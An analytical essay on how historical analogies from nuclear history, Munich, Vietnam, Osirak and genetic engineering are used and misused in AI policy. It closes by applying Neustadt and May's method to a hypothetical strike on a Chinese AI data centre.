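Hatz reviewed 43 studies that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that most of their uses of that history did not require AI and nuclear technology to be very similar.

Nuclear history can supply concepts for analyzing new technologies. One group of researchers combined the theory of arms races with the theory of patent races and found that investing in AI safety could increase the overall danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Their model uses ideas from Cold War strategy, but its conclusion follows from its assumptions about AI developers, not from what the superpowers did.

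Nuclear history can also supply warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project's failure to keep its secrets from Soviet spies and concluded that AI developers should not postpone safety research until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time. Finally, nuclear history can make bold proposals easier to discuss, as the Baruch Plan does for international control of AI.

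Several of the studies that Hatz reviewed take an idea from nuclear power stations. They propose requiring AI developers to show in advance that certain risks are below an agreed level, as reactor owners must.

Even Gibbons finds it helpful to compare the head of an AI company to an American president, who can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. The head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others may later use to harm millions of people. The comparison is a reason to ask whether one person should have so much power, even though a missile kills people within the hour and a model does so only if somebody misuses it.

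This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it has limits. Hatz included only works that made recommendations for AI after engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, so her review cannot show how often the comparison misleads people. For a warning to hold, the two cases must also be more alike than she suggests, because a warning is a prediction that something will fail. Ord's warning is persuasive because AI companies also have rivals with capable spies, so the causes of the original failure are still present.

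FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* draws on earlier nuclear arms races to warn that unrestrained competition over AI will speed the spread of unsafe technology. To judge that warning, a reader would need to know what made those races dangerous and whether AI companies face the same pressures. A prediction that bombing a data centre will cause a five-year delay needs an even closer match between the cases, because whatever caused the delay in the old case has to be present in the new one.

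### Munich, Korea and the Vietnam War

The Munich agreement of September 1938 is probably the most influential analogy in modern foreign policy. Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, hoping this would satisfy Hitler. Germany occupied Prague the following March and invaded Poland that September. Many politicians concluded that giving way to an aggressor only brings a larger war later.

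President Truman used this lesson in July 1950, when he asked Congress to support the defence of South Korea. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) quotes him calling it "the fateful lesson of the 1930's". During the Cuban missile crisis, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that a blockade would be almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich. Kennedy chose the blockade. His brother Robert had compared a surprise air strike to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, so the President heard at least two historical lessons that supported opposite choices.

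The best-documented case is the American decision in 1965 to fight a ground war in Vietnam. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to investigate whether analogies shaped the decision or only helped to justify it. Khong concluded that leaders also use analogies to help them work out what kind of problem they face, how much is at stake, what they might do about it and how likely each option is to work.

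The three past cases that mattered most in 1965 were Munich, Korea and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. At a White House meeting that July, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Vietnam as ambassador, compared staying out with Western indolence at Munich. The comparison was an argument for fighting, but it was little help in deciding how to fight.

The Korean War did more to determine which option President Johnson chose. American troops had saved South Korea in 1950, which suggested that they could save South Vietnam. But China had entered that war when American troops approached its border. Johnson therefore sent ground forces to South Vietnam and gradually increased the bombing of North Vietnam, without invading it. In Khong's account, the Korean analogy explains why Johnson chose this option over withdrawal or a much heavier attack. If officials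 had added the analogy only afterwards to persuade the public, it would not explain that choice.

George Ball, a senior State Department official, saw that the comparison with Korea was weak. In an October 1964 memo he pointed out that South Korea had a stable government and United Nations backing, and had been openly invaded. None of this was true of South Vietnam. Ball thought the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu was a better guide. McGeorge Bundy, the National Security Advisor, replied in a June 1965 memo that France had been fighting an unpopular colonial war with a divided public at home. The American public was also divided by the time the United States withdrew its troops in 1973. More than 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese died in the war, which North Vietnam won in 1975.

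Khong's evidence doesn't completely settle whether the analogies drove the decision. Officials write memos to persuade one another as well as to think, and in interviews years later they had reasons to present a disastrous choice as an honest mistake. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* describes how politicians also "reason in reverse", choosing a policy first and finding a lesson to support it. After Vietnam, some supporters of military intervention wrote histories in which the United States could have won. Within the same government, one official may sincerely believe an analogy that another repeats because it is useful.

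### Why some events come to mind first

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis tried to explain why leaders draw on particular past cases. He argued that they learn most from events that they experienced themselves, that happened early in their adult lives, or that had great consequences for their country. The last major war is usually one of these events. Dean Rusk, Johnson's Secretary of State, for example, had been in charge of Far Eastern affairs at the State Department when North Korea invaded the South.

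Jervis added that people remember whether a policy succeeded better than they remember why. They then repeat policies that came before a success and avoid those that came before a failure, even when the policy had little to do with the result. For American officials today, the invasion of Iraq and the bombing of Iran are probably the most vivid cases. An official who helped plan the strikes of June 2025 saw aircraft destroy their targets and return safely, but it may take years to learn what Iran does with its remaining uranium.

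Experiments suggest that even an irrelevant reminder of the past can influence a decision. In one of three experiments that Thomas Gilovich described in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), 42 political science students read about an imaginary crisis in which a hostile neighbour threatened a small democracy, and recommended what the United States should do. Gilovich varied details that should have made no difference. Some students read that officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall and that refugees were fleeing in railway boxcars, which recalled the Second World War. Others read about Dean Rusk Hall and refugees in small boats, which recalled Vietnam. The students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful American response.

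Experience may not protect people much from being swayed by irrelevant comparisons. In the other two experiments, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players more highly when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. Because the groups were small, the results are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

Ghilani and colleagues tested larger groups on real events and found much weaker effects. In their first two experiments, 132 Belgian students and 392 British adults read about either Munich or the Treaty of Versailles. One text blamed the Second World War on weakness towards Hitler in 1938, and the other on the harsh terms the victors imposed on Germany in 1919. Everyone then read an invented newspaper article about the Iran nuclear deal. Half read a version that described the American approach as tough, and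 half read one that described it as conciliatory. Participants estimated how likely Iran was to use its nuclear programme for civilian or military purposes.

The lessons did not clearly have the expected effect on either group as a whole. Reading about Munich was expected to make people more worried by a conciliatory approach, and reading about Versailles to make them more worried by a tough one. Across the team's four experiments, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had read a lesson condemning the present policy would be more pessimistic than someone who had not about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

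Among participants who knew less than average about the current situation, the effect was 0.24 standard deviations, or about 57% on the same measure. This is a reason for concern about AI, because officials have had decades to learn about Iran's centrifuges, but nobody has dealt with a rival on the verge of superintelligence, and most people in government know little about how developers train a model. Officials may therefore be more open to a simple historical lesson than in a familiar kind of crisis. However, participants in an online experiment have less reason than a president to think hard about the answer.

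### Few cases, and mostly famous ones

The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* observes that reasoning by analogy has the same weaknesses whether someone is choosing a restaurant for a first date or deciding if a country should invade Iraq. But people go to many restaurants and can learn from the bad ones, whereas only two peacetime air strikes have destroyed a country's main reactor: Israel's attacks on Osirak and on the Syrian reactor. Even if both had worked, they would be weak evidence that such strikes usually succeed, because a method that works only half the time has a one-in-four chance of succeeding twice in a row.

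People also remember an unrepresentative set of cases. Munich is famous because a terrible war followed the concession. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that governments make a major concession in 100 disputes, and ten of these end in war. If people remember eight of the wars but only four of the other 90 disputes, two-thirds of the concessions they recall will have ended in war, although the true rate was 10%. Governments sometimes make this worse by hiding the concessions that worked, as Kennedy did with his agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey.

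Historians also cannot rerun events to see what would have happened otherwise. People who cite Munich usually assume that Britain and France would have done better to fight in 1938. They may be right, because Czechoslovakia had a strong army and good border defences. But Britain had very few modern fighters and only part of its radar network, so a war might also have gone worse. With a single case, nobody can separate the effect of the concession from everything else that differed between 1938 and 1939.

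History provides so many cases that a determined person can usually find one to support any policy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby uses nuclear history to suggest that it might be stabilising if China's AI became somewhat more powerful. His evidence is that atomic bombs have been used in war only when the United States alone had them. Supporters of sabotage cite the same period to argue that governments should prevent a rival from catching up.

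Deciding which cases count before looking at how they turned out helps researchers avoid picking only those that support a conclusion. Fuhrmann and Kreps did this in their study of attacks on nuclear programmes, which includes attacks that few people remember and decisions not to attack. Their list still can't show what would have happened if governments had chosen differently, and someone has to judge whether an AI project belongs on it.

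### Four technologies that AI partly resembles

Comparing AI with several technologies makes one vivid case less likely to dominate. In work for RAND, Vermeer compared it with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments and scientists had managed them. The first four columns of the table give Vermeer's ratings, and the last applies the same questions to advanced AI.

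| Question | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering, about 1975 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it pose security or safety risks? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but experts disagree about how serious they are |
| Is it dual-use? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it hard to enter the field? | Yes | Less and less | No | No | Hard to train the best models, easy to adapt a published one |
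| Are there physical things to control? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, but not trained models |

Vermeer concludes that the right precedent depends on how AI develops. An international system like the nuclear one might suit AI that could do great harm, requires large resources and depends on equipment that inspectors can monitor. AI that poses little risk could follow the example of the internet, whose designers shared their work freely and agreed on technical standards among themselves. But Vermeer doubts that this openness would work between rival countries that do not share the designers' values. The American attempt to control encryption is mainly a warning against relying on limits that apply only to software.

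If AI is both dangerous and easy to build, Vermeer thinks genetic engineering may be the best guide. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared that this could create a microbe that caused cancer, so leading scientists voluntarily stopped the riskiest experiments. Academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under restrictions.

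A later attempt at restraint went less well. After 2013, the new technique CRISPR made it much easier to edit genes, and scientists called for a moratorium on heritable changes to human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Other researchers had known about the project and had not stopped it. Scientists again called for a worldwide moratorium, but many leading researchers now opposed one.

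Asilomar is also a poor guide to restraining a rival government. Five Soviet scientists attended the meeting and joined the agreement while their government was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. Vermeer deliberately leaves biological weapons out of the comparison. That is reasonable for a study of how scientists manage research, but it omits the part of the history most relevant to a contest between the United States and China.

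AI can also move from one column towards another. As algorithms improve and companies publish model weights, a policy based on the nuclear column might work for the newest models but fail for models from a few years earlier.

### Testing the Osirak analogy

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught a Harvard course on the use of history in government, proposed a method for checking a historical analogy. Officials first write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. They then list how the past case is like the present one and how it differs, and only then discuss what to do.

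Suppose American officials learn that AI systems do most of the research at a Chinese company's largest data centre. An adviser tells the president that the strike on Osirak worked, so the United States should strike the data centre. The first table sorts what the officials know about each case.

| | Osirak in 1981 | The Chinese data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Israel destroyed the reactor, France never rebuilt it, and Iraq had no bomb ten years later | Its location and approximate power use, and that China has nuclear weapons |
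| Unclear | Whether Iraq could have made enough plutonium without France noticing | How good the AI is, whether copies exist elsewhere, and how soon the company could resume its research |
| Presumed | The raid is the reason Iraq had no bomb | The project will soon give China a decisive advantage, a strike would prevent this, and China's retaliation would be bearable |

The adviser's claim that Osirak "worked" belongs in the bottom row, because historians dispute whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Most of the argument for attacking the data centre belongs there too. The second table compares the cases.

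| | Likeness | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A large, fixed building that aircraft or missiles could destroy | The company can copy its AI to another site in advance, whereas Iraq had no second Osirak |
| Timing | Delay may make an attack less useful | Osirak had not started up, but the data centre is already running |
| Evidence | The attacker has to guess what the owner intends | Foreign technicians and inspectors visited Osirak regularly |
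| Recovery | The owner has skilled staff and reasons to continue | Iraq needed France to rebuild, but China has other data centres |
| Retaliation | The owner's government would be furious | Iraq was already fighting Iran and had no nuclear weapons |

The United States could probably hit the building, so that step of the adviser's argument holds, although attacking mainland China would be far more difficult and dangerous than Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The attack would probably also cause some delay, because the company would lose expensive chips and perhaps experienced staff. But we can't infer from Osirak how long the delay would last, because Iraq could not replace its reactor, while China could move the research to other chips.

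Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long it would take a country to redirect its computing power to a national purpose in an emergency. The president would learn much more about the likely delay from that measurement than from the history of a French reactor.

The remaining steps in the adviser's argument either fail or depend on something other than Osirak. A later war and years of inspections ended Iraq's nuclear programme, and no American president could plan on the same happening to China. We can't infer how a nuclear power would respond from Iraq's failure to retaliate effectively. Whether the project would give China a decisive advantage depends on facts about AI. If the advantage would come gradually, the president has little reason to attack, even if the Osirak strike was a complete success.

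The same method weakens an argument that an opponent might make to the president: Osirak backfired, so bombing the data centre would only make China try harder. Iraq's nuclear effort was small in 1981 and had plenty of room to grow, whereas Chinese companies already invest heavily in AI. China could still respond by bringing its companies under state control, pooling their chips and hiding the work, but the opponent would need evidence about Chinese policy, rather than Iraq's reaction, to show that it would.

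Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new information would change a decision, a lesson they took from the American swine flu campaign of 1976. After a soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and planned to vaccinate the whole country. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, asked what evidence would persuade the government to store the vaccine and wait. His colleagues never properly considered the question. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. The government stopped the campaign that December after some of those vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis.

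The adviser should be able to answer Alexander's question too. If the adviser learned that the company kept a copy of its AI at another site, that ought to count strongly against a strike. The opponent should say whether it would matter if the whole project depended on one building and a machine that nobody could replace. If neither can name anything that would change their mind, they are probably just citing Osirak to support an opinion they already held.

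Officials should also consider cases the adviser did not mention. In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa, the United States fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. American officials believed it was making chemical weapons for Osama bin Laden, largely because a soil sample appeared to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. The factory made ordinary medicines, and the United States never publicly proved that it made anything else.

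Al-Shifa resembles the data centre in ways that Osirak does not. It was a working commercial plant with civilian customers, and nobody could tell from outside whether it also had a military purpose. Sudan, like Iraq, could do little to retaliate, so al-Shifa is no better than Osirak as a guide to how China would respond. But considering it would prompt the president to ask how American intelligence knows what the data centre's chips are doing, and who else depends on them.
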